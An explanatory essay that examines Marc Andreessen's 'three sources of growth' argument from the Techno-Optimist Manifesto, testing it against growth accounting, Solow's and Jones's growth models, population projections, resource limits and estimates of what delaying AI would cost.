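# Andreessen's "three sources of growth" argument in the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

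## The argument and Andreessen's case for it

The "three sources of growth" argument comes from *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist. He argues that an economy can grow only by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. He thinks the first two will run out, which leaves technology as the only lasting source. Later in the essay he calls artificial intelligence (AI) a "universal problem solver" and warns that slowing it will cause deaths. Together, these passages form an economic and moral case against regulating or pausing AI.

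Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the browser company Netscape. He later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm that buys shares in young companies and profits if they succeed. Much of its money is now in AI. In January 2026 the firm announced that it had raised more than $15 billion across five funds, its largest fundraising ever, including $1.7 billion for AI infrastructure, Reuters reported. In August it raised a further $1.1 billion for chips, robots and other hardware, according to *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (Deutscher, 2026). The sales of two start-ups it had backed, the coding tool Cursor and the model marketplace OpenRouter, are together worth over $8 billion to the firm, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8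 Billion Bonanza*. Andreessen also co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on productivity and jobs, according to *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (Rugaber, 2026). His financial stake in AI is a reason to check each step of his argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

Andreessen published the manifesto on 16 October 2023. It runs to about 5,000 words and takes up the themes of his June essay "Why AI Will Save the World", as Meyer (2023) noted the next day in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Much of it reads as a creed, in short sentences that begin "We believe". Instead of footnotes, Andreessen gives a list of people to read, including the economists Paul Romer and William Nordhaus. He states the sentence about the three sources as plain fact, without "We believe".

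### Growth, productivity and capital

Growth is the yearly rise in an economy's total output, adjusted for inflation. Growth per person is the yearly rise in output per person. If output rises by 3 percent in a year and the population by 1 percent, output per person rises by about 2 percent. In a country with a shrinking population, output per person can rise even when total output is flat.

Productivity is output per hour of work. Since total output is just the hours worked multiplied by the output of each hour, the growth rates add up, near enough:

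growth in output ≈ growth in hours worked + growth in productivity

Much of Andreessen's worry about falling populations is about whether productivity grows fast enough to offset the fall in hours worked. If an ageing country works 1 percent fewer hours each year while its productivity rises by 1.5 percent, its output still grows by about half a percent. If productivity rose by only half a percent, output would shrink.

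Capital means the produced things that people use in production, such as machines, buildings and software. An hour of work can yield more either because the worker has more capital or because somebody has found a better way of doing the job. To separate the two, economists subtract the part of growth that extra labour and capital account for. They call the remainder total factor productivity and use it as a measure of technology because they have no better one. Andreessen does not draw this distinction and writes only that economists "measure technological progress as productivity growth".

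### The argument in seven steps

Andreessen does not number his claims. The first five steps below come from the manifesto's "Technology" section, and the last two draw on its "Intelligence" section. Long passages on markets and capitalism separate the two sections.

1. Societies grow or decline. Andreessen states this outright: societies, "like sharks, grow or die". Not growing is stagnation, he adds, and it ends in "collapse, and ultimately death".
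2. Growth has three sources. He states this too, and lists them: "population growth, natural resource utilization, and technology".
3. Population is falling in rich countries. Stated: "Developed societies are depopulating all over the world". He also suggests that the world's total "may already be shrinking", which is more than the argument needs.
4. The use of natural resources cannot rise without end. Stated: it has "sharp limits, both real and political".
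5. So technology is the "only perpetual source of growth". Stated, as the conclusion of the passage.
6. AI is a "universal problem solver". Stated, but in the later passage. The reader has to supply the link back to growth, namely that AI will carry a large part of future technological progress.
7. So slowing AI brings stagnation and deaths. Andreessen states the half about deaths: "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He nowhere writes that slower AI means stagnation. The reader must supply that half.

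The first five steps form an argument by elimination. There are three candidate sources of growth, and two fail, so the third remains. This works only if the list is complete, and economists object that it leaves out capital, among other things. Ruling out people and resources also does not show that technology can keep improving forever. For that, Andreessen relies on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", the idea that technological advances speed up further advances. But he also calls for a deliberate push on technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", which suggests that the acceleration is not guaranteed.

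The manifesto offers some support for the step from technology to AI. Andreessen calls intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress" and expects AI to enlarge it. Yet he names two "cornerstone resources" for lasting growth, intelligence and energy, and he is as enthusiastic about nuclear power as he is about AI. On his view, a country that slowed AI but built a thousand reactors would still be expanding one of the two resources. Inferring stagnation from deceleration is also a jump, because he defines stagnation as not growing at all and uses deceleration for anything that slows technology down. He lists both as enemies, on separate lines, and does not claim there that one causes the other.

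Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes, pandemics and "wartime friendly fire", so delaying it leaves some of those people to die, which he calls "a form of murder". This claim does not depend on his three-sources theory of growth, and someone could accept either one and reject the other.

### Why technology comes first

The best evidence for Andreessen's view is long-run history, and he opens the manifesto with a quotation about it from the writer Marian Tupy. Humans foraged for some 290,000 of their 300,000 years. Even after farming began, progress was so slow that a person from Sumer in 4000 BC would have recognised most of the tools and work of Norman England. Living standards took off only in the eighteenth century. People and natural resources had always been there, so neither alone can explain the change, and new knowledge is the obvious candidate for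 the missing cause.

Andreessen then goes beyond his list of three sources and argues that technology has always been the main source of growth and "perhaps the only cause", because it made the other two possible. Farming methods determine how many people a given area can feed, and he cites the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops in the twentieth century, as the answer to starvation. The usefulness of natural resources also depends on technology. Uranium, for example, had little use until physicists learned to split the atom.

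Andreessen writes that resource use has "sharp limits", but a few pages later he wants everyone's energy use to rise a thousandfold. These claims are consistent only if technology can move the limits. He thinks nuclear fission has already done so for energy and that politics is preventing its use, which is presumably what he means by "political" limits.

Andreessen also counts population out as a lasting source of growth, but he agrees with the economist Julian Simon that people are "the ultimate resource", since more people means more new ideas. He imagines abundance raising the population to 50 billion or more, and the larger population then producing more technology. This appealing loop slightly weakens his elimination argument. If ideas come from people, a shrinking population threatens technology as well, so technology can't simply take over as a separate source of growth.

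Andreessen argues that better technology improves lives by lowering prices. A new method lets a firm make the same goods with less labour and material, and competition pushes the price down towards the lower cost. Buyers have money left over, as if they had received a pay rise, and they spend it on other things. This spending gives rise to new industries, which employ the workers and capital that the old ones no longer need. He believes this is what has happened over the last 300 years.

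To show that the public gains most from this process, Andreessen cites Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture "about 2%" of the economic value it creates, with the other 98 percent going to everyone else. The citation is sound. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the work, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, puts the estimate at 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation, for American business outside farming over the postwar period. Surplus means the gain from an innovation beyond what it costs to produce. Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 7 percent of this gain at first, but their share shrinks each year as their advantage fades, leaving them with 2.2 percent over the life of the innovation. Andreessen's "50:1 ratio" between public and private gain is rounded up somewhat, since 2.2 percent gives about 44 to 1.

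Andreessen uses Nordhaus's estimate to defend technology companies, but Nordhaus used it partly to question their share prices. He asked what could justify the rise in internet and computer shares between 1995 and 2000, and worked through an example in which productivity growth in that part of the economy jumps from 5 to 15 percent a year. The gain would start at roughly $75 billion a year. If the companies could keep 90 percent of it, their value would rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise on the stock market. But companies had historically kept only 2.2 percent of such gains, so 90 percent looks wildly optimistic.

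The figure helps Andreessen's argument by countering the view that only investors lose when AI slows down. If past patterns hold, the public would bear most of the loss of a beneficial technology, and the firm that makes it would bear little. But the figure has no bearing on how many sources growth has, and an average over postwar business innovations can't show whether AI's benefits outweigh its dangers.

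### Pethokoukis's defence

Several journalists scorned the manifesto. In Gizmodo, Lucas Ropek called it "a hodgepodge of bad libertarian economics" and singled out Andreessen's sentence naming productivity growth, powered by technology, as the main driver of economic growth. James Pethokoukis, whose pro-technology book *The Conservative Futurist* had come out two weeks before the manifesto, replied in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* that the sentence is "total Econ 101 stuff". He quoted Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate well to the left of Andreessen: "Productivity isn't everything, but in the long run, it's almost everything." He also cited a line from Gregory Mankiw's college textbook that ranks long-run growth above unemployment, inflation and everything else macroeconomists study.

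His most useful source is an explanation by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, based on diminishing returns. A second oven greatly increases a baker's output, but a third helps less, and a tenth stands idle. Adding bakers to a kitchen of fixed size also brings diminishing returns. A country therefore cannot keep growing just by adding capital or labour, and technological progress has to drive growth in the long run.

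Pethokoukis is right about the sentence he defends, which was a poor target for Ropek's criticism. Andreessen's argument and the textbook one both arrive at technology by elimination, and neither mentions AI, but they eliminate different things. The St. Louis Fed rules out capital and labour because each extra unit adds less than the one before. Andreessen instead rules out population and natural resources, arguing that population is shrinking and resources are limited. Economics supports his conclusion better than it supports his reasoning.

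Pethokoukis also interviewed Andreessen soon after the manifesto appeared and published the conversation as *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. In it, Andreessen links caution to stagnation. He says American productivity grew about twice as fast before the late 1960s as it has since, and he puts much of the blame on the precautionary principle, which he describes as the idea that nobody should be allowed to introduce a technology until they have proved it harmless. He says prices collapsed where innovators had a free hand, as in electronics and media, and soared in health care, education and housing, where they did not. He projects that a college degree will cost a million dollars and a wall-sized television a hundred. He sees the same precautionary thinking in the response to AI. He does not return to the list of three sources or explain how he arrived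 at it.

This is the closest he comes to defending the missing half of the seventh step. He argues from analogy, and the argument is thin in places. He suspects that productivity in the stagnant sectors has fallen, but admits, "I don't know whether this has been measured".

### The restatement of January 2026

On 29 January 2026 Andreessen gave a fuller version of the argument on Lenny's Podcast, Lenny Rachitsky's interview show. According to the summary on the episode page, Lenny's Podcast's *Marc Andreessen*, AI is arriving "at the perfect moment to counter demographic collapse and declining productivity". The quotations that follow are from a third-party transcript, Rachitsky and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen* (2026).

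Andreessen says people feel that they have lived through fifty years of rapid technological change, but according to the statistics, US productivity has been growing at about half its 1940–1970 pace and a third of its 1870–1940 pace. Meanwhile, birth rates in many countries, including the United States and China, have fallen below two children per woman, and he expects those populations to shrink over the coming century. He concludes that "we actually need AI to work", both to raise productivity growth and to do the jobs that there won't be people to do. When asked whether the timing matters, he adds a step missing from the manifesto's argument, that "depopulation without new technology would just mean that the economy shrinks".

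This version leaves out natural resources. Growth now comes only from hours worked, which are falling, and output per hour, which is growing slowly. The argument is more orthodox than the 2023 one, and better, since it no longer depends on the disputed list. It is also more modest about AI. He says that even if AI tripled productivity growth, the economy would only return to the rate of change that Americans lived with between 1870 and 1930. He made a similar case within two weeks to Jeetu Patel, the president of the network equipment company Cisco, in a conversation that a16z's *Marc Andreessen* (2026) describes as being about how AI may end a 50-year productivity slump.

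Andreessen's warning of a shrinking economy refers to total output. Output per person could still rise in a country with fewer people if productivity rose, and the half-speed productivity growth he complains of is still growth, despite his phrase "almost no technological progress". He also compares a future with AI to a future without new technology, but hardly any proposal to regulate or pause AI would stop all new technology. Regulators and laboratories actually choose between AI sooner and AI later. Comparing those options requires an estimate of how much a delay of a given length would reduce growth, and Andreessen does not offer one.

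## Are there only three sources of growth?

Economists split growth into parts with a method they call growth accounting. The standard equation has three terms, but they are not Andreessen's three:

g_Y = g_A + a·g_K + (1 − a)·g_L

Each g is a yearly growth rate. Y stands for output, A for total factor productivity, K for capital and L for labour. a is capital's share of income, the part of a country's earnings that goes to the owners of capital. Economists use it as a weight because, in a competitive market, an input earns roughly what it adds to output. A common round figure for a is one third.

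Suppose total factor productivity rises by 1 percent a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 0.5 percent. Output then grows by 1 + (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 0.5), or about 2.3 percent. Capital contributes 1 percentage point of that, as much as technology and three times as much as labour, but Andreessen's list does not include it.

The list has other gaps. Schooling makes an hour of work worth more without any new invention. Trade lets a country make what it is good at and buy the rest. Output also rises when people move into jobs that suit them better. Andreessen acknowledges some of these sources elsewhere in the manifesto. He endorses David Ricardo's theory of the gains from trade, and in his section on markets he writes that easing a dictatorship's grip on production and trade "leads to rapidly rising incomes and standards of living". Farmers who are newly allowed to sell their own harvest,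 for example, will grow more with the tools they already have. That growth comes from better rules, which fall outside his definition of technology as "new knowledge, new tools".

A defender could broaden "technology" to cover everything that raises total factor productivity. The list would then be close to complete, but "technology" would include free trade, good schools and sensible property law. A country that slowed AI could keep improving all of these. Andreessen needs the broad meaning for his list to be nearly complete, but he has to switch to a much narrower one to get from the list to AI.

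### Why capital does not rescue growth

Leaving out capital weakens Andreessen's argument less than it seems to. The American economist Robert Solow showed why in a 1956 model. If capital's share of income is a third, doubling the capital behind each worker raises that worker's output by only about 26 percent. People who save a fixed share of their income then save 26 percent more, but replacing worn-out machines costs twice as much. Eventually all their saving goes to replacing machines and equipping new workers. Capital per worker then stops rising, and so does output per person, unless technology improves.

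The growth in the worked example above could not last, for the same reason. Capital was growing by 3 percent and output by only 2.3 percent, so the returns on new capital would keep falling until the two rates matched. With the same progress in technology and the same growth in labour, total growth would settle at 2 percent. Extra workers would contribute half a point, and technology would contribute the other 1.5 points, which is all of the growth per person. Technology contributes more than its direct 1 point because a more productive economy also saves more and builds more capital.

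So Solow's model supports step 5 of Andreessen's argument, as long as "growth" means growth per person.

Solow also tried to measure technology's contribution. In "Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function" (1957), he studied the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour of work roughly doubled. He calculated that growth in capital could explain about one eighth of the increase, and he attributed the rest to technical change.

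Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for anything that let the country produce more from the same capital and hours, so his result gives less support than it seems to for Andreessen's claim that technology is the main source of growth. Solow said that a better-educated workforce would show up in it. Better management and mistakes in the data would too. Another economist of the period, Moses Abramovitz, called this unexplained part of growth a "measure of our ignorance".

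Economists have since given more weight to innovation, and in October 2025 three scholars who study how it drives growth won the Nobel prize in economics. Half went to Joel Mokyr, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, for work on the conditions that let technological progress sustain itself. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of creative destruction, in which firms with better products drive out older ones. Andreessen lists Mokyr among the "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto. The prize is a fair sign that mainstream economists share Andreessen's view of what drives growth. They have also asked where new technology comes from, which Solow's model leaves unexplained, and their answers fit his views less well.

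### Ideas come from people

Stanford economist Charles Jones has done much of this work. He now co-leads the Federal Reserve's task force on productivity and jobs with Andreessen, and is on leave at a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*.

His theory starts from a peculiarity of ideas, which is that any number of people can use one at the same time. A second baker needs a second oven but can use the same recipe. Income per person therefore depends on how many ideas exist in total, and more people can find more of them. Aghion and Howitt's 1992 model already had this feature, as Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, points out. Jones adds that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In his semi-endogenous version the stock of ideas, A, grows at the rate

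g_A = α · N^λ · A^(−β)

where N is the number of people looking for ideas and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort: if it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and if it is lower they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast discovery gets harder as knowledge piles up.

For g_A to hold steady, the growing number of researchers has to offset the growing difficulty exactly. This gives the long-run formula

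g_A = λn / β

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. That number can outpace the population for a while, as a larger share of people go into research, but not forever. In the long run n is population growth.

How much this matters depends on the size of β. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, estimated β by comparing growth with the research effort behind it. It found that in the American economy between 1930 and 2015, the growth produced by a given amount of research fell by about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. Dividing that decline by the growth of total factor productivity, about 1.5 percent a year, gives a β of a little over 3, and Jones uses 3.

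Estimates for single industries vary widely. Bloom and colleagues found a β of only 0.2 for computer chips but as much as 7.2 for maize, and on one of their two measures cotton research became more productive over time. No one can count ideas directly, so the figure for the whole economy relies on total factor productivity and has all the faults of that measure of technology. But they found a decline in research productivity almost everywhere they looked, including in data on thousands of American companies.

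With β at 3 and λ at 1, a population growing by 1 percent a year supports growth per person of only a third of a percent. American growth per person has been several times higher. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) attributes only about a fifth of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to changes he regards as temporary. Americans spent longer in education, the economy wasted less of its talent and capital, and a rising share of the world's people worked in research. For more than fifty years, these changes pushed growth well above the rate that is sustainable under the theory. None of them can continue indefinitely, since people can't spend their whole lives at school and the share of workers doing research can't pass 100 percent.

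This objection is deeper than the one about missing capital. Andreessen rules out population as a source of growth and keeps technology. In Jones's theory, technology cannot keep growing at a steady rate once population stops growing, so a reader who accepts step 3 has a reason to doubt step 5. Andreessen partly concedes the point when he agrees with Julian Simon about "the ultimate resource", and he lists "depopulation" among his enemies.

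### What happens if the population shrinks

Jones finds that with a constant population, living standards keep rising without limit, though more and more slowly. When the population shrinks, fewer people look for ideas each year, and the remaining ideas are harder to find if β is above zero. Discoveries dwindle so fast that all future growth adds up to a finite amount, so income per person levels off while the population heads towards zero. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

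His formula for where income ends up, in a slightly simplified form, is

final income ÷ today's income = (1 + βg / λη)^(1/β)

where g is today's growth per person and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both are 1 percent, with λ at 1 and β at 3, the answer is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. People would end up roughly 60 percent richer than today and stay there. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2, an alternative pair of values that also fits the evidence, they would end up about 90 percent richer. Knowledge would take between 85 and 133 years to get halfway to its final level. Even in the older models, where ideas do not get harder to find, income would stop at about 2.7 times its present level.

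Jones dismisses the possibility that capital could make up the difference. It could if the population shrank faster than machines wore out, because each survivor would then have more and more machines. But populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent a year at most, and capital wears out at 3 to 5 percent or more.

He also lets people in the model choose how many children to have, and finds that the outcome depends on when society acts. If it acts early enough, it can return to growth in both population and income. He calls this outcome the "Expanding Cosmos", and it closely resembles Andreessen's hope of 50 billion people inventing things. If society waits too long, even the best possible policy leads to the Empty Planet, because by then there are so few people relative to existing knowledge that the discoveries of a few more would hardly raise living standards.

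The result is milder than the manifesto's "collapse, and ultimately death". People in Jones's model stop getting richer but do not get poorer, unless they also start to forget what they know. Jones says he is not forecasting, and he names several ways to avoid this stagnation, including AI that does some of the work of finding ideas.

### Is the world's population already shrinking?

Andreessen's suggestion that the world's population "may already be shrinking" was wrong when he made it and still is. The newest full projections listed by the UN Population Division, from 2024, show a population of 8.30 billion in July 2026, growing by 0.83 percent a year, according to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight fall by 2100.

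His other claim, that developed societies are depopulating "all over the world", is partly right. By 2024 the population had peaked in 63 countries and areas, including Japan, Germany, Russia and China, and the UN expects this group to shrink by 14 percent over thirty years. But the UN expects the population of the United States to grow until at least 2054. The European Union's population is also still growing and should peak in 2029, according to CNA's *EU population to peak in 2029 before long-term decline* (2026).

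Andreessen may have confused the number of people with the number of births. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), that births per woman worldwide have probably fallen below the level needed to replace each generation, for the first time in history. Of the 236 countries and territories they studied, 219 had a downward trend of their own and none was levelling off. A population can keep growing for decades after births fall this low because the large generations born earlier are still having children, which demographers call momentum. Even so, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, much sooner than the UN does, according to Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026).

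The world's population should keep growing for at least another thirty years, with much of the growth in countries that now do little research, such as Nigeria and Pakistan. In Jones's theory, economic growth depends on the number of people looking for ideas, wherever they live, because ideas cross borders. If these countries educate more scientists, the number of researchers worldwide could keep rising well after the numbers in Japan and Germany have begun to fall.

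Recent evidence also counts against the gloomier view of low birth rates. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) compared countries' birth rates with their later economic output. A country with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had, on average, about 26 percent more output per working-age adult in 2020. That difference in births is large, about half of the worldwide fall since 1950. Total output was no lower, even with fewer workers. Wages followed a similar pattern across local areas in the United States.

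Acemoglu and colleagues favour the explanation that firms short of young workers invent and adopt machines to replace them. Countries with lower birth rates produced more patents for labour-saving technology, and their total factor productivity grew about 15 log points (some 16 percent) more over thirty years, according to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026). To separate the effect of a shortage of young people from that of a small population, Acemoglu and colleagues used differences in countries' Second World War death tolls, and concluded that the shortage of young people was what mattered.

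This supports Andreessen's belief in technology but weakens the case for his alarm about depopulation. It does not refute Jones, because a country with few births can borrow inventions from the rest of the world, which was growing throughout this period. Comparisons between countries can't show what would happen if the global number of inventors fell, because that has never happened in modern times.

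### How sharp are the limits on resources?

Andreessen gives no figures for his "sharp limits", but rough arithmetic shows that his thousandfold rise in energy use would warm the planet by tens of degrees once poorer countries had caught up with rich ones. An average American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts, counting fuel burned in factories and power stations on their behalf. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or from a clean reactor. If eight billion people each used 1,000 times as much, they would release more than 70,000 terawatts of heat, over half as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. At 2 percent growth a year it would take about 350 years to get there, so this limit does not matter in any period that policymakers plan for. But Andreessen calls technology a "perpetual" source of growth, and energy use cannot grow perpetually unless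 people settle other planets, as he hopes they will.

Ecological economists think the limits are much closer. Herman Daly, a founder of the field, described the economy as a part of the natural world that takes in energy and materials and gives back waste, and so cannot outgrow the planet. On this view, capital and cleverness can stretch natural resources but can't replace them, just as a better oven saves gas but can't make bread without flour. Efficiency also makes goods cheaper, which encourages people to buy more of them, so total resource use can rise even while each unit takes less. Technology would then be a way of using resources faster rather than a separate source of growth. Many in this tradition would welcome a smaller population. Li Junhua, a UN under-secretary-general, was more cautious. He called the earlier and lower population peak "a hopeful sign" for the environment but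 added that each person's average impact still has to fall.

The usual reply is that growth measures the value of what people produce, not its weight. A better medicine can be worth more than an old one and contain no more material. Andreessen makes a version of this point, and notes that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago. But the population has roughly tripled since then, so the country's total emissions are well above what they were, and warming depends on the total. His example shows that technology can weaken the link between growth and pollution, but may not weaken it enough to keep total emissions from rising.

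A smaller population would not be enough to solve environmental problems either. Kuruc (2026) accepts that it could help in some respects, but argues that the technologies needed to solve them "do not fall from the sky. People build them." He adds that an ageing electorate may be less willing to vote for long-term remedies.

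## Would slower AI mean economic stagnation?

Even if technology is what sustains growth per person, a warning about AI requires two more leaps, from technology in general to AI in particular and from slower progress to no progress.

Elysian's *Yes, I am a techno-optimist*, a survey of replies to the manifesto, quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias on the "techno-optimist's fallacy", the mistake of inferring that every instance of technological progress must be good because progress has been an enormous good overall. People can make the same mistake about growth, since any one technology may add little even if technology as a whole adds a lot. The economic historian Robert Fogel calculated in 1964 that without railways the United States of 1890 would have been only a few percent poorer, because boats and wagons would have carried much of the freight. Later economists have put the loss higher,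 but Fogel's question is still the right one to ask about AI, namely how much worse the next best alternative would be.

The economist Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto but disagreed with parts of it in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*. Most of the benefit of an invention goes to people who spent nothing on it, such as copycats and later inventors. Andreessen calls this philanthropy, and Smith replies that philanthropy never supplies enough of anything. Private firms therefore do too little research, and governments have to make up the shortfall with public funding, patents and tax credits. Smith gives the Covid vaccines, the Human Genome Project and the internet as examples. He also defends bureaucracy and monopoly, two of the manifesto's other "enemies". A competent bureaucracy can approve a project faster than the courts can. Monopolies such as Bell Labs' parent company and Google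 could afford research that mostly benefited others, including the work behind the transistor and generative AI.

If Smith is right, the pace of technology depends on many policies besides limits on the speed of AI development. He thinks the return on extra research spending is still very high. A government that slowed AI and spent much more on other research might end up with more growth or less, and Andreessen's list of three sources isn't enough to tell which.

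### What a delay costs

Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 3 percent with it. If AI arrives on time, an output of 100 becomes 103 after a year. If AI arrives a year late, output is 102 after that year and then grows by 3 percent a year. Output is permanently about 1 percent lower than it would have been, but growth still reaches 3 percent. The delayed economy reaches each level of output about four months late.

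As a rule of thumb:

percentage of output lost ≈ years of delay × percentage points that AI adds to growth

A ten-year delay would cost a little over 9 percent of annual output, slightly less than the rule gives, because of compounding. These losses are large, since 1 percent of a $30 trillion economy is $300 billion, and they recur every year. But output keeps growing, so the economy does not stagnate. If AI brings only a one-off gain, say 5 percent more output once every firm has adopted it, an economy that starts late eventually catches up completely.

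The example fails if the delay never ends. After fifty years, an economy growing at 2 percent would produce 39 percent less than one growing at 3 percent. Nuclear power gives Andreessen a precedent. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States has fewer than a hundred working reactors today. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle. Cost overruns and cheap gas also played a part, but he is right that a restriction can outlast the reason for it. A pause with no end date is therefore a much bigger economic risk than a fixed one. Even if the delay never ended, though, the economy in the example would keep growing at 2 percent.

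It also fails if 2 percent growth isn't assured. In Jones's semi-endogenous theory, growth fades as the population shrinks, so an economy that never got AI could end up close to real stagnation. A third possibility is that AI speeds up its own development and growth keeps rising. If growth reached 20 percent a year, an economy one year behind would produce about 17 percent less than it could have, though it would still be only one year behind.

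The example also assumes that AI would be the same product if it arrived later. Joshua Gans, an economist who studies innovation, gave a reason to doubt this soon after the manifesto appeared. He argued that technology advances when people confront its faults, and cited Andreessen's own browser. The internet had existed for decades but was clumsy to use and poor at getting information from one source to many readers. The browser came from taking those frustrations seriously. Gans thinks a society made up entirely of techno-optimists could well be one of "technological frustration".

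On this view, time spent fixing an AI system's faults could produce a system that people trust and use more, which would recover part of the lost output. But Gans was defending criticism, not delay. His example also gives a reason against delay, since people learned what was wrong with the early internet by using it. A pause that kept AI systems out of use would leave some of their faults undiscovered.

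### How much growth could AI add?

The cost of a delay depends on how much AI adds to growth, and estimates of that differ more than twentyfold. "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), by Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known low estimate. It multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI would affect by the average cost saving. Acemoglu estimated that about 20 percent of work was exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all work. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent, total factor productivity would be 0.66 percent higher after a decade. That is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, so a year's delay would cost less than 0.1 percent of output.

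Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in "AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?" (2024) but interpreted the evidence on its inputs differently. They estimated a gain of between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. In November 2025 Anthropic, which sells AI models, put the gain in output per hour at 1.8 points a year over a decade. It based this on its model Claude's estimates of how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken a person working alone. In January 2026 it cut the figure to about 1 point after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails.

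Acemoglu's figure now looks too low. He based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, but AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) now finish work that those chatbots could not attempt. Anthropic's figure looks too high, because a task done in a tenth of the time in a chat window may involve a much smaller saving once somebody has checked the result and fitted it into the rest of the job. If the boost is around 1 point, a year's delay would cost close to the 1 percent in the worked example.

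All three estimates include only the gains from using AI to do existing work more cheaply. They leave out the discoveries AI might make, which are the strongest part of Andreessen's case.

### AI in place of missing researchers

Jones's theory supports a better argument for Andreessen's view than the one in the manifesto. If machines can look for ideas, discovery no longer depends on births. The number of AI researchers depends on chips and electricity, which companies can add much faster than a country can raise and train scientists. With Jones's values of 3 for β and 1 for λ, the effective number of researchers, people and machines together, would have to grow by 6 percent a year to keep income per person growing at 2 percent, and a shrinking population could not manage that without machines.

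OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) explains that each generation of scientists has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, so training takes longer and specialisms get narrower. AI might ease this problem too, because a company can train a model once on the literature of many fields and then run thousands of copies, whereas each human researcher has to start from nothing.

This argument also fills a gap between the case for technology and the case for AI, because it explains why AI might differ from other inventions. AI could increase the supply of ideas in general, while an invention such as a better reactor adds only one. The economist Robin Hanson, who also expects innovation to stall as populations shrink, regards human-level AI as one of the few things that could prevent the stall.

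There is already some evidence from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). For every eight hours of human labour, the research staff now get 3.1 workdays of effort from agents, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. As recently as June, the agents' total effort was smaller than the humans'.

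Economists argue, however, that bottlenecks can keep extra research effort from producing as much extra discovery. Speeding up some steps of a project leaves the others as slow as before. If AI did 46 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go less than twice as fast. If AI did 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the gain therefore comes only when AI can do nearly everything. Until then, researchers spend a growing share of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. Help Net Security lists this, along with computing power, as a possible constraint on progress. In other sciences the slow steps are often physical. A drug trial has to follow patients for months or years, even if AI designed the drug quickly.

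The bottleneck argument is a good reason to expect smaller gains than the headline figures. It is weak support for expecting only small gains, because the agents' success rate doubled in seven months and today's bottleneck may not last long.

Timing is a bigger problem for Andreessen's argument. Even on Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's forecast, the world's population will grow until 2056. If AI researchers arrived in 2030 instead of 2028, they would still arrive decades before the shortage. Ideas are already getting harder to find, so help would be useful sooner, but the loss from delaying it is the ordinary one described in the worked example. The prospect of a shrinking population is a strong argument against giving up AI for good, but a much weaker one against slowing it by a few years.

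### Has productivity slowed for fifty years?

In *Marc Andreessen*, the January 2026 podcast, Andreessen said that productivity growth is half its 1940–1970 pace and a third of its 1870–1940 pace. He was roughly right about the first comparison but badly wrong about the second. Robert Gordon, an economist as gloomy about recent innovation as Andreessen, calculated in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that output per hour grew by about 1.8 percent a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8 percent from 1920 to 1970 and 1.6 percent from 1970 to 2014. The most recent rate is a little over half the 1920–1970 rate. But output per hour rose only about fourfold from 1870 to 1940. If 1.6 percent were a third of the pace in those years, it would have grown by almost 5 percent a year and risen nearly thirtyfold.

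The slowdown paused from about 1995 to 2004. As firms adopted computers and the internet, productivity growth rose to nearly 3 percent a year, then fell again. So a new technology can raise productivity growth across the economy, as Andreessen hopes, but the effect can fade within a decade.

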